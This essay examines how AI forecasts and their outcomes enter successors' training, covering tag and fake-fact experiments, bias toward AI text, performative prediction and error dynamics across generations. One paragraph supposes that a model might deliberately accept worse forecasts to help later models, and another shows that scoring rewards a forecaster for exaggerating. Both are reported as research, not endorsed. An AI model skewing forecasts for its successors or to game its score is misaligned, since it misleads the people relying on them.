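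The cake and tag experiments tested different things, so their results need not conflict. In the tag experiment, the model practised on thousands of questions where the tag predicted the answer. In the cake experiment, nothing in the fine-tuning text made a famous name more predictive than an invented one, so any preference had to come from pretraining. The 40,000 documents also agreed with one another, which may have left little for reputation to add. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model will automatically give more weight to a source that looks authoritative. For forecasts, it suggests that how often a number appears could matter more than who gave it.

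A model typically came to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). A single page like Calder's is far below that. With the total number of documents fixed, more varied documents made the model much better at using the claim in its reasoning. A forecast that appears in news stories, forum threads and company reports is therefore more likely to affect a successor's thinking than one that a thousand websites copy word for word. Forecasts about elections or wars might get that kind of coverage, but forecasts on most bot tournament questions won't.

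Evidence on stronger warnings suggests that the phrase "an AI system estimates" may do little to make a model cautious about a claim. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented stories, including one about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Some of the documents began and ended with emphatic notices that everything in them was untrue. Across the tests, models trained on documents with these notices identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

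The notices hardly changed the results. After training on the Sheeran documents, the model treated the story as false in 22% of its answers, whether or not the documents carried notices. For 50 invented people and things from different fields, the figure was 12% with notices and 7% without. Penman calls this Negation Neglect, following Mayne and colleagues, who studied the problem earlier in 2026. The experiment used one fairly small model, and other language models graded the answers, but Penman also credits Slocum and colleagues with observing the same thing early on.

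The models interpreted such notices correctly when the document was in their prompt, but when they were trained on it, they learned the claim without the warning. A successor that finds an old forecast through a web search may therefore treat "80%, according to an AI system" as one system's opinion, while a successor trained on the same sentence might retain the 80% without its source, or even just that the airline was going to fail. No experiment has tested this, and the analogy is imperfect because a notice at the top of a long document is easy to separate from the claims below it, whereas a forecast's source is usually in the same sentence as the number.

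### AI text with and without a label

A model's trust in AI forecasts may depend on more than their track record. There is evidence that models favour AI-written text in general, and also that they judge text less favourably when it is labelled "AI".

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models mostly chose the item with the AI-written description, and did so more often than human judges did. The models were not told who had written each description, so their preference was for the writing itself.

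*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the published data, which include 21,828 valid choices by five models. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. But the models had no detectable preference for their own writing. On average, they chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the general pattern, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of ten points, but it cannot rule out a difference of three. Żatuchin is the only author and works partly for a company, Rankfor.AI, though the analysis reproduced all 75 of the published figures.

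GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the closest these data come to a predecessor and its successor. They chose each other's texts slightly less often than expected from the general pattern, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only one pair.

In an older experiment, Tan and colleagues gave models a question with two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. The models leaned towards passages they had written themselves by about 15 percentage points more than towards the others. Żatuchin suggests that this may be a preference for agreement, because a passage that a model writes in answer to a question restates the answer it would already give. This matters for forecasts because a predecessor and a successor trained on much of the same text will often make similar ones. If the successor then relies on the predecessor's number, it may be treating agreement as confirmation, even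 though both forecasts came from the same articles.

Labels can bias models toward text labeled as human-written. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, who retold one story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models judged which version better matched the intended style. The models picked the AI version 49% of the time without labels, 30% with correct labels, and 64% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore shifted the models' choices by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 points for the human judges.

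The wording of the label made little difference. The models marked down the AI version even when the label credited an "award-winning AI". Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up a human prejudice against machine creativity in training. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test where the bias came from. Literary style also can't be checked against an outcome, as a forecast can, so a model that marks down AI poetry could still rate AI forecasts highly.

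A published AI forecast often has an AI-written explanation, whose style a successor may favor, and an AI label, which may count against it. How the two would balance on a factual question is unknown. The preference for AI writing could also affect which text reaches a successor before it evaluates any forecast. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier findings that a common type of search system ranks AI-written passages above human passages with the same meaning. A forecasting bot that uses such a system would read more AI-written analysis than its share of the web would suggest. Developers who use language models to select training text might also keep more AI-written reasoning, although none of these studies examined that.

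### From tags to forecasts

The tag experiment has a fairly direct counterpart in forecasting:

| In the experiment | With forecasts |
|---|---|
| A tag of six random characters | "Model X estimates" |
| An alias, such as xyz | An event, such as Calder Air's bankruptcy by 31 March |
| The person named in the definition | The probability, such as 80% |
| Answers to questions about the alias | The resolution and later news about the event |
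| New definitions without questions | New forecasts by Model X, not yet resolved |

If the analogy holds, a successor that trains on many accurate forecasts by Model X will absorb Model X's newer forecasts more deeply, even before anyone knows the outcomes. But the analogy relies on several untested steps. It also leaves out that a published forecast can affect its own outcome, such as whether an airline survives, whereas a definition could not affect whether Cleopatra was a queen.

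The best response to a forecaster's probability is often to adjust it. If events that Model X puts at 80% happen only 60% of the time, a successor should read Model X's 80% as 60%. The experiment didn't test this kind of correction, because the alias xyz either belongs to Cleopatra or it doesn't, and the model could only use the definition or disregard it. The result therefore gives no reason to think that training would teach a model to correct a forecaster's probabilities, instead of simply raising or lowering its trust in the forecaster.

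Outcomes are also noisy. The experiment compared a tag that was always right with one that was always wrong, using 1,000 people for each. Good AI forecasters differ much less. Suppose one system gives the actual outcome more than a 50% chance on 80% of its questions, and another does so on 75%. If they forecast different questions, each would need about 560 for the five-point gap to be twice its standard error. A successor model would have to detect a gap that small from scattered documents, many of which never mention the outcome. It could more easily learn that AI forecasts as a whole are better than guesses in internet comments.

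That broader lesson would require trust to pass from one named model to others. The tags were exact strings, and the experiment does not show whether a good record for one would have helped a similar one. The never-seen tag did succeed, but this is not evidence of transfer, since the model had equally little reason to connect it with either of the tags it knew. Research on literary style is a little more informative. In a second study, Haverals and Martin had 14 models judge one another's stories, and the label "AI" lowered a story's ratings regardless of which model had written it. Language models can therefore respond to AI authorship as a category, but the study does not show whether Model X's good forecasting record would lead them to trust Model Y.

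A successor that learned that AI forecasts are usually right might also treat its own answers as AI forecasts, and state its probabilities with more confidence than its evidence supports. This could happen even if the model can't recognize its own writing. Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Developers routinely train chatbots to identify themselves as AI systems, and this could be enough for a model to class its answers as AI forecasts. No published experiment has tested whether reading about accurate AI forecasters makes a model more confident in its own forecasts.

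Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a more speculative possibility. Training text includes works on functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for every agent that reasons in the same way. A model that absorbed this principle, and recognized later models as similar to itself, might accept a worse result now to make events easier for them to predict. This would weaken the argument that a predecessor has nothing to gain from what its successors learn, because its motive would come from the principle and not from its training reward. The researchers offer this as a reason to study implicit meta-learning further, but their experiments don't show any model behaving this way.

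## Why a good record may not show foresight

A successor that learns to trust accurate forecasters benefits only if their accuracy came from foresight. When forecasts are public, some of the accuracy can come from people's reactions to them. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes this with a short formula, in which publication pulls an event's chance towards the forecast:

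chance after publication = (1 − α)p + αf

Here p is the base probability and f is the published forecast. Publishing the forecast moves the event's real chance some fraction of the way from p to f, and that fraction is the *influence strength*, α. The forecast has no effect if α is 0, and the real chance becomes f if α is 1. Calder Air is an extreme example, with an α of 1, in which publication raised the chance of bankruptcy from 60% to the published 80%. With an α of 0.3, the same forecast would have raised the chance to 66%.

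### Random guesses that look informed

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing and tosses a coin to decide whether to give each event a 90% or a 10% chance. If every event has a base probability of 50% and nobody publishes the guesses, about half of the events will happen in both the 90% group and the 10% group, and the record will show that the guesses are worthless.

Suppose a website publishes the guesses and α is 0.3. Events given 90% happen 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 62% of the time, and events given 10% happen 38% of the time. This example follows from the formula but isn't Chan's. The forecaster still knows nothing, yet the events it calls likely happen more often than those it calls unlikely. About 70 forecasts are enough to put a 62% success rate two standard errors above the 50% expected from coin-tossing, so even a short track record would seem to rule out luck.

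The table shows how the same guesses would look at other strengths of influence.

| α | How often events given 90% happen | Gap between forecast and frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40 points | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 36 points | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 28 points | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 1 | 90% | 0 points | 0.09 |

A good Brier score is harder to get through influence alone than a good success rate. At an α of 0.3, the random guesses score 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. In this example, random guesses beat 0.25 only if α is above 0.5, however far they are from 50%.

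But a model in training can learn to adjust the forecasts. If it sees many pages from this website, it can learn that "Yes" follows "90%" about 62% of the time. Reading 90% as 62% and 10% as 38% gives a Brier score of 0.236 on the published record, so training rewards the model for using the guesses of a forecaster who knows nothing. If the forecaster then gives the model a guess that nobody else will see, the model will still answer 62% or 38%, when the true chance is 50%. Its average score on such questions is 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by ignoring the guess and answering 50%.

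### The error that the record hides

The third column of the table is the calibration error that anyone can see in the record. The formula gives its size:

f − [(1 − α)p + αf] = (1 − α)(f − p)

The forecaster's true error is f − p, but the recorded error is smaller by a share α because the forecast influences the outcome. A forecast of 90% for an event with a base probability of 50% is 40 points too high. If α is 0.3, the recorded error is 28 points. A reader who lowers such forecasts by 28 points will still be 12 points too high for events that the forecast doesn't affect.

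If α is below 1 and is the same for every question, a record can be perfectly calibrated only if the forecasts match the base probabilities on average. Partial influence can therefore make a calibration error look smaller but can't hide it completely.

However, α will differ between questions. Suppose that a forecaster gives many tennis players an 80% chance of winning and many airlines an 80% chance of failing. The forecasts have no effect on the players, and 80% of them win. The airlines each have a 60% base probability of failing, but creditors react so strongly to the forecasts that 80% of the airlines fail. The record is perfectly calibrated in both groups, although the forecaster was 20 points too high on every airline. Its accuracy on tennis would make its airline forecasts look even more credible.

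Chan asked whether a forecaster who cares only about its score would report the base probability honestly. The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by stating its true belief, as long as the forecast has no effect on the event. Chan proves that under drift no such rule rewards honest reporting, except when the base probability is exactly 50% or the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

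Suppose α is 0.3 and the forecaster knows that the base probability is 80%. An honest forecast of 80% has an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecast of 100% raises the event's chance to 86% and has a better average score, 0.14. So a developer who picks the forecaster with the best score for others to imitate may pick one that exaggerates. Two forecasters may exaggerate to different degrees by accident, and the selection will favour the bolder one.

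### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Publishing a forecast can also ruin the record of a forecaster who was right. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate. Schools then give those pupils extra help, which the districts hope will make the predictions wrong.

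Suppose an event has probability p if no forecast is published. In a simple model, publishing a forecast f changes that probability to p(1 − βf), where β is the strength of prevention. If β is 0.8, a forecast of 100% would lead people to remove 80% of the risk, and a lower forecast would lead them to remove less. This formula is only an illustration, and there is no published estimate of β for AI forecasts.

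Suppose an engineer's model correctly gives a dam a 90% chance of failing, and β is 0.8. The owners make repairs, and the chance falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 25%. Across many such dams, only a quarter of the warnings come true. Their average Brier score is 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, although every warning was correct when the model made it.

A successor trained on this record might learn to discount the model's warnings. It might also learn that dams in this condition fail 25% of the time, which is true only of dams whose owners received a strong warning. If it then publishes a 25% forecast, the owners do less, and the real chance of failure is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 72%.

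Chan describes a milder version of the same problem, called reversion, in which only extreme forecasts make the predicted outcome much less likely. If a forecaster says that a candidate is almost certain to win, the candidate's supporters may stay home. In Chan's formula, publishing an accurate forecast of 95% lowers the candidate's chance to 59%, while publishing an accurate forecast of 70% lowers it only to 67%. The forecaster would look overconfident on its most extreme forecasts and nearly perfect on the rest.

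A successor model could therefore misjudge where forecasters are most reliable. Forecasts of bank runs would seem to show more foresight than they did, because frightened depositors withdraw their money and help cause the runs. Forecasters of dam failures would get too little credit, because dam owners acted on the warnings and prevented the failures.

### Why a streak of true predictions can mislead

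False predictions prompt people to look for a mistake. King and Mertens argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that self-fulfilling predictions are unusually hard to correct, because the outcome matches the prediction even if something went wrong in making it, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

They illustrate this with police captains who get daily computer predictions of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the predictions random, but nobody knows. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas. The officers record more crime there, as they would have done almost anywhere, and after a month the captain is pleased with the system. Another captain uses the predictions only to share out the difficult patrols fairly and doesn't change how many officers each area gets. The predictions fail in her precinct, and she starts asking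 questions. A third sends officers away from the predicted areas to reduce the officers' stress. Recorded crime falls there, so she also sees that something is wrong.

The example of the invented captains shows that the same worthless predictions can produce a good, useless or terrible record depending on what their readers do. It is not evidence of how often this happens. A successor model trained on the three records might infer that the system works well in one precinct and badly in the others, and attribute the difference to the precincts.

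The captain whose predictions failed can also call the software company to find out what went wrong. A model in training has only the record, where a run of false predictions looks the same whether the predictions were random or people acted on good warnings. The model could therefore learn to treat good warnings as bad predictions.

King and Mertens point out that a prediction can affect how people record an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark the pupil's essay generously, even if the pupil has done nothing differently. In the police example, the number of reports may rise while the level of crime stays the same. Forecasting questions are open to this problem when their wording leaves room for judgement. Staff deciding whether a country had "major unrest" may lean towards the answer in a well-known forecast. A question about whether Calder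 Air filed for bankruptcy leaves much less room for judgement, because there is a court record.

In some cases, acting on a prediction makes it impossible to discover that it was false. King and Mertens describe doctors who use a test to predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies, and the prediction is correct. If the doctors do this every time the test gives that result, the test will have a perfect record, but nobody will have learned whether any of the patients could have recovered.

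If people act on a prediction and it comes true, their reason for believing it also looks like a good one, even if that reason was the forecaster's fame, the prediction's convenience, or a shared prejudice. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people will accept a figure such as 11% more readily from an AI than from a human, because they have learned from science fiction that machines think that way. If so, precise AI forecasts could gain more influence for reasons unrelated to their quality, and the outcomes would then appear to justify the precision.

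King and Mertens call this a *credibility feedback loop*. They distinguish it from an *outcome feedback loop*, in which the altered outcomes become data for new predictions. In AI training, a credibility loop would make forecasts seem credible because of outcomes they had influenced, while an outcome loop would inflate confidence. Both could persist across generations of models.

### When data can separate foresight from influence

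With enough data, a researcher can sometimes work out how much of a forecaster's accuracy came from its forecasts influencing the outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when this is possible. It assumes that the researcher has the forecaster's inputs, the forecast and the outcome for each case, and wants to know what would have happened under a different forecast.

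If a forecaster always gives the same number to cases with the same inputs, no amount of data will show whether its forecasts affected the outcomes. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of failure to every airline with ageing planes and a large loan due in the spring, and 80% of those airlines fail. Perhaps 80% would have failed without a forecast, or perhaps only 60% would have, and publishing the forecasts caused the other failures. The data fit both explanations because no airline of this kind ever got a different forecast.

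Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested how a learning program behaves in this situation. Using real census data on income, they simulated the effect of forecasts on outcomes and trained a simple model on 200,000 cases. Its inputs were each person's details and an earlier model's forecast, and it put all its weight on the forecast. When they replaced the earlier model with one trained on scrambled data, the simple model's errors became large, regardless of how strongly the forecasts affected outcomes. A model trained without the forecasts did better.

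The experiment shows, on a small scale, a successor relying too much on its predecessor. It also shows that relying on a forecaster can be a mistake even if the forecasts have no influence, because the forecaster may change. But the models in the experiment were linear formulas. A language model has much other information about airlines and is less likely to depend on a single number.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three conditions under which a researcher can separate the forecast's effect from everything else.

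The most dependable way to measure a forecast's effect on the outcome is to use randomness in the forecasts. If airlines with the same finances sometimes get a forecast of 80% and sometimes 60%, for reasons unrelated to their prospects, the researcher can compare how many fail in each group. This comparison can't show the effect of a 10% forecast if the forecaster had no chance of giving one. In the simulations, even a small amount of randomness was enough.

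Language models provide some of this randomness by accident. A model can give two different probabilities after reading the same news summary, as in Turtel and colleagues' training pairs. Such differences could help a researcher measure influence, but not if the model found different articles each time, because then a higher forecast might reflect real bad news about the airline. Many forecasting bots combine several answers before publishing, which removes most of the randomness. A forecasting site could create better data by withholding some forecasts at random.

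A researcher can also separate the forecast's effect from the underlying pattern if the forecasting rule is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose an airline's risk of failure rises in a straight line with its debt, but the model's forecasts rise more and more steeply. If actual failures also curve upwards, the curve must come from the forecasts. This works only if the researcher already knows that the underlying risk follows a simple pattern and that the forecast's effect is added to it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this mismatch to be common because modern prediction models are so complex. But nobody knows the underlying pattern for elections or bankruptcies well enough to be confident.

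The last condition is that forecasts come in separate categories. If a website labels every airline above a certain score "high risk", an airline just above the cutoff will be almost identical to one just below it, apart from the label. A sudden jump in failures at the cutoff would show the label's effect. Unless that effect simply adds to the effects of everything else, the comparison is reliable only near the cutoff. AI forecasters usually give percentages, which have no such cutoffs, but headlines may create them. A newspaper might write that an airline will "probably" fail if the forecast is 51%, but not if it is 49%.

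#### Why weak influence does limited harm

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also studied a model that learns which inputs go with which outcomes but ignores the forecasts' influence on those outcomes. It loses accuracy when a different forecaster takes over, and the loss grows with the square of the influence strength, α. They multiply the forecast by α and add the result to the outcome, so their α is defined slightly differently from Chan's.

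The drift formula gives the same pattern. If a successor learns from events with published forecasts and then answers a private question, influence adds α²(f − p)² to its average Brier score. For the random forecaster with an α of 0.3, this is 0.3² × 0.4² = 0.014, the difference between 0.264 and 0.25. For Calder Air it is 1² × 0.2² = 0.04, which is why an answer of 80% scored 0.28 and an answer of 60% scored 0.24. With an α of 0.1, the random forecaster would add a negligible 0.0016.

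A forecaster's reputation is more sensitive, because apparent skill grows in proportion to α rather than its square. With an α of 0.1, the random forecaster's events happen 54% and 46% of the time. It would take about 625 forecasts to distinguish this clearly from chance, but AI systems can easily make that many. Weak influence could therefore give a worthless forecaster a slightly good reputation while doing almost no damage to a successor's probabilities on the same kind of question. The successor's probabilities would be damaged if it also relied on that reputation for other questions.

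#### What the training text leaves out

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues complain that the standard datasets in machine learning rarely record what earlier models predicted. Forecasting websites record predictions but usually leave out the inputs. The Calder page gives only a paragraph of reasons, while a real forecaster might have read a hundred articles. FutureSearch's BTF-2 dataset includes the research behind each forecast, but FutureSearch released it after the events, so the forecasts had no influence on them to measure.

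The other, more serious gap is that almost no page records who read a forecast or what they did about it. To estimate α for Calder Air, a researcher would want to know how many people read the travel blog, how many of them cancelled a booking, and whether the fuel supplier had seen the 80% forecast before it asked for cash. Some of this exists in company files, but it won't be in a successor's training data.

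Even with complete records, a forecast's effect on the outcome can be hard to measure. The analysis by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumes that a forecast affects only the case it is about. But passengers who avoid Calder Air because of a forecast book with its rivals. Comparing the airlines would then exaggerate the forecast's effect, because it hurt one airline and helped the others. Several AI systems may also publish similar forecasts at the same time, as on the Bright Line Watch page. If the event then happens, nobody can tell which forecast people reacted to.

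### If later models also publish

One might reply that none of this matters if the successor's forecasts will also be public. Those forecasts would influence events too, so the successor should predict what happens after publication, which is what the record contains.

The old frequencies are the right ones for a successor to learn if it gives the same forecasts on the same public questions to the same readers. In the analysis by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the extra loss is zero when the new forecaster gives the same forecasts as the old one.

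But the successor may give different numbers because it has learned from the record. When the random forecaster said 90%, the event happened 62% of the time. A successor that has learned this publishes 62% for the next such event. This lower forecast raises the event's chance less than the old one did, so the real chance is only 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 54%. The successor's forecast is 8 points too high, even though it read the record correctly and its own forecast is public.

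The reply also treats accuracy after publication as a good enough goal. Research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that affect what they predict, separates two standards. A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the outcomes that occurred while this one was in use. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. In general, a model can meet either standard without meeting the other. A track record can show that a forecaster is stable but not that it is optimal, because optimality depends on what would have happened under other forecasts.

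*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. The paper first proves that a forecaster can always learn to be well calibrated by adjusting to its own past results, however its forecasts affect events. The forecaster doesn't need to understand why people react as they do. Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's result, the proof shows how to find such forecasts, and it holds even if people's reactions change abruptly at some threshold.

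Perdomo then shows that perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless. In his example, the event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecast of 50% makes the chance 51%, and a forecast of 50.1% makes it 49.1%, so no single number is exactly right. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25 and its forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. If it had always forecast 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and its score would have been 0.01.

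The example is artificial because events in it follow the forecast almost completely. It proves that such a case can exist but doesn't suggest that real forecasts are like this. Most readers would also recognize from a Brier score of 0.25 that the forecasts contained no information. But an observer who tested the calibration of these forecasts in every possible way might conclude that the forecaster was good at its job and had no influence on events.

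The reply fails more plainly in four practical situations.

Most customers who pay for an AI forecast have no reason to publish it. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop. When a successor trained on public forecasts answers these customers' questions, it may rely on event frequencies that publication distorted. Private forecasts can also affect outcomes, because the customer may be the person who decides them. For example, a manager who is told that a project has a 7% chance of success may cancel it.

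Advice on a decision needs a separate probability for each option. The fuel supplier wants to know how likely Calder Air is to fail if the supplier keeps giving it credit, and how likely if the supplier asks for cash. A record of what happened after 80% forecasts combines both kinds of case. Deciding whether to publish a forecast is similar, since it depends on the difference between the base probability and the probability after publication.

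The most accurate public forecast may even be the wrong one to give as a warning. In the dam example, a forecast of 90% leads to repairs that cut the chance of failure to 25%. For the published forecast to match the actual chance of failure, the model has to give 52%, because the owners then make only enough repairs to bring the chance down to 52%. That forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but about twice as many dams would fail as with the 90% forecast.

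Audiences also change. A successor from a famous company may have more readers than its predecessor, or the public may have grown tired of AI forecasts. Suppose that for ten years schools have given extra help to every pupil with a poor forecast, and most of those pupils graduated. A successor trained on these results could learn that such pupils usually graduate. If the district then loses the money for extra help, the successor's forecasts will be far too optimistic when pupils most need a warning.

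### How strongly forecasts move events

How much these problems matter depends on the size of α, which no published study has measured for AI forecasts. The available evidence comes from company statements, research on human forecasts and prediction markets, and cases where the effect is obvious.

Theo Summer, who co-founded Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times. The founder of a company with the same story told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, though this might be luck, according to the same post.

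If these claims are true, the bets probably moved prices, since a trader who keeps buying an underpriced contract pushes its price up. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of Mantic, told reporters that his company's forecasts were "probably already having a small impact" because customers use them in trading decisions. Preseen's other founder says hedge funds are among the quickest buyers. These are guesses by people who sell forecasts, and nobody has independently checked them.

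Trading on a forecast can change a price without changing the event. If an AI system buys Kalshi contracts on a hurricane, their price may rise, but the purchase has no effect on the hurricane. Trades directly affect the outcome only when the question is about a price, such as whether a share will close above a certain level. Even then, $1.9 million would make little difference to the shares of a large company, although several big funds following similar forecasts might. Trades can affect other events only if the resulting prices influence people who can change the outcome.

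Elections are the most familiar case. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that a market price can change behaviour because it is public. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate, but each keeps giving as long as the others do. Once they can all see the same price, and know that the others can see it too, they may all stop at the same time.

The evidence that public forecasts change people's behaviour is mixed. Nechepurenko cites 2014 work by Rothschild and Malhotra, which found that the effects vary with the situation and that people often overstate them. He reads the research as showing much stronger reactions among donors, party officials and journalists than among ordinary voters. That seems plausible, since a donor has more reason than a voter to avoid backing a loser. But he works for a private company and didn't measure any effect himself, so his paper is more useful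 for identifying possible effects than for judging their size.

Nechepurenko's main example shows why a forecast's effect on events is hard to measure. Before the presidential debate of 27 June 2024, Polymarket put the chance that Joe Biden would withdraw at about 19%. By the next day it was about 50%, and in July he withdrew. Donors and party leaders had seen both the debate and the market price. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the market caused their reaction, and the data can't show how much it contributed.

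Nechepurenko expects a price to have more influence if it stays at its new level. Donald Trump's price on Polymarket jumped by 11 percentage points after the debate, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it had started. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, it rose by the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko built an index that predicts more influence in the second case, though he had to estimate some of its inputs and didn't test whether anyone behaved differently. If he is right, a single AI forecast will usually have less effect than one that a site repeats for weeks.

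The most influential forecaster also may not be the most accurate. Nechepurenko cites a study by Clinton and Huang in which the most visible prediction market in the 2024 election was the least accurate of those compared. A successor that judged sources by how often events followed their forecasts might overrate a well-known source if its forecasts influenced those events.

The effect is clearest where the person who reads a forecast also controls the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list several cases from earlier research. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. House price estimates on the website Zillow affect what buyers pay. Doctors choose treatments partly based on how ill they predict a patient will become.

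An experiment from the 1960s resembles the random forecaster. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an American elementary school that a test had identified pupils who would soon make remarkable progress, but they had actually chosen about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, as King and Mertens recount, those children had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the others. The predictions involved no foresight, yet they came true more often than chance would explain. But the teachers saw these children every day and believed that the predictions came from a scientific test. Readers of a forecast on a website rarely have that much control over the result.

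Astral Codex Ten describes the opposite case, in which a forecast didn't change its reader's plans. Its author asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with compliance verified cryptographically. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He belongs to a movement that is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty, so he was the kind of reader whose reaction might have made the forecast come true. He was dismayed but didn't change his plans, because he thought the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at. If other readers do the same, α will be close to zero on questions where people already have strong commitments.

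On many questions, a forecast has no effect on the outcome, or one too small to detect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a prediction may have no effect if people use it only to describe the world, or if the forecaster has no economic power. A forecast can't change the path of a storm or an inflation figure that has been calculated but not yet released, and it can hardly change who wins a tennis match. A forecaster with a long and accurate record on questions like these, made before the answers were available, must have had some foresight. A successor model could safely learn from that record that the forecaster is good at these subjects, but it would still know very little about how well the same forecaster predicts the decisions of creditors and donors who read its forecasts.

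## What happens over several generations

When each new model learns from the previous model's forecasts and their outcomes, an error in the forecasts can shrink, persist or grow. The result depends mostly on how people react to forecasts, how much each model copies earlier ones, and whether outcomes are known before developers train the next model. Nobody has measured these factors for AI forecasts, so the following illustrative calculations use invented numbers.

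### Errors that fade

Suppose a website posts questions about a new batch of similar events every year, each with a base probability of 50%. In the first year, a model gives every event 90% for no good reason. With an influence strength (α) of 0.3, 62% of the events happen, as they did when the random forecaster gave 90%. The next model, trained on those outcomes, publishes 62%, and 54% happen. The third model publishes 54%, and the fourth 51%.

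With this kind of influence, each generation's error is α times the previous generation's. The error here falls from 40 points to 12, then to 4, then to 1. If α were 0.9, it would take 22 successors to cut the error to a tenth. If α were 1, as in the Calder Air example, the error would never shrink, because events would happen exactly as often as the model predicted, whatever the prediction was.

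A successor may also copy part of the old number. The *anchoring weight*, w, is the weight it gives to a predecessor's number beyond what the outcomes justify. If w is 0.5, the second model publishes the average of the old forecast (90%) and the observed frequency (62%), which is 76%. The copied half carries over all of the old error, and the other half carries over a share α. In each generation, the error therefore shrinks by a factor of

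w + (1 − w)α = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

| Model | α = 0.3, no anchoring | α = 0.3, w = 0.5 | α = 0.9, no anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second | 62% | 76% | 86% |
| Third | 54% | 67% | 82% |
| Fourth | 51% | 61% | 79% |

Anchoring slows the correction but doesn't stop it. With an α of 0.3, forecasts come within one percentage point of the base probability by the fourth successor without anchoring, and by the ninth when w is 0.5.

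An error persists if every new model repeats it. Suppose a bias from training, which the outcomes don't correct, makes each successor add five points to the forecast it would otherwise have published. Without anchoring, the forecasts settle about 7 points above the base probability. With a w of 0.5, they settle about 14 points above it, because each model inherits part of its predecessors' five points and then adds its own.

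If forecasts prevent what they predict, each model can be wrong in the opposite direction from the last. In the earlier example of the dams, a 90% warning cut failures to 25%, and a successor's forecast of 25% let them rise to 72%. A third model's forecast of 72% brings them down to 38%. The swings get smaller and end near 52%. The forecasts would swing less if each successor learned from all the past years, not just the latest.

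Researchers had shown that models trained only on their predecessors' output get steadily worse. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, gave a more general proof that errors can fade. If new real data also arrive in every round and each model trains on everything collected so far, the models approach the true pattern in the data under fairly general assumptions, but they may do so slowly. If real data make up 30% of each round's new material, the proof guarantees only that the error shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.3), where t is the number of rounds. At that rate, the error falls to a half after 10 rounds and a quarter after 100.

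Wang and colleagues show that models settle on the bias instead of the truth if their real data always come from the same biased source. Outcomes that forecasts have influenced are such a source, at least for a successor meant to estimate the base probability. The comparison is loose because the bias in Wang and colleagues' work stays fixed, whereas a forecast's influence on outcomes changes whenever the forecast does.

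### Errors that confirm themselves

Errors faded in the first example because a slightly lower forecast had a slightly smaller effect. But people sometimes react only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose every fuel supplier demands cash from any airline whose published chance of failure is above 50%, and this demand raises the airline's actual chance of failure from 10% to 90%.

If the first model publishes a forecast of 51%, 90% of the airlines fail. The second model learns from this and publishes 90%, and 90% fail again. If the first forecast had been 49%, only 10% would have failed, and every later model would have published 10%. Publishing either 90% or 10% produces that same failure rate, so the forecast stays the same in every later generation. Anchoring makes no difference once the old forecast matches the observed frequency.

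Both records are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.09. A successor trained on one of them has no way to learn that the other was possible, and its score would not favor the outcome in which most of the airlines survive.

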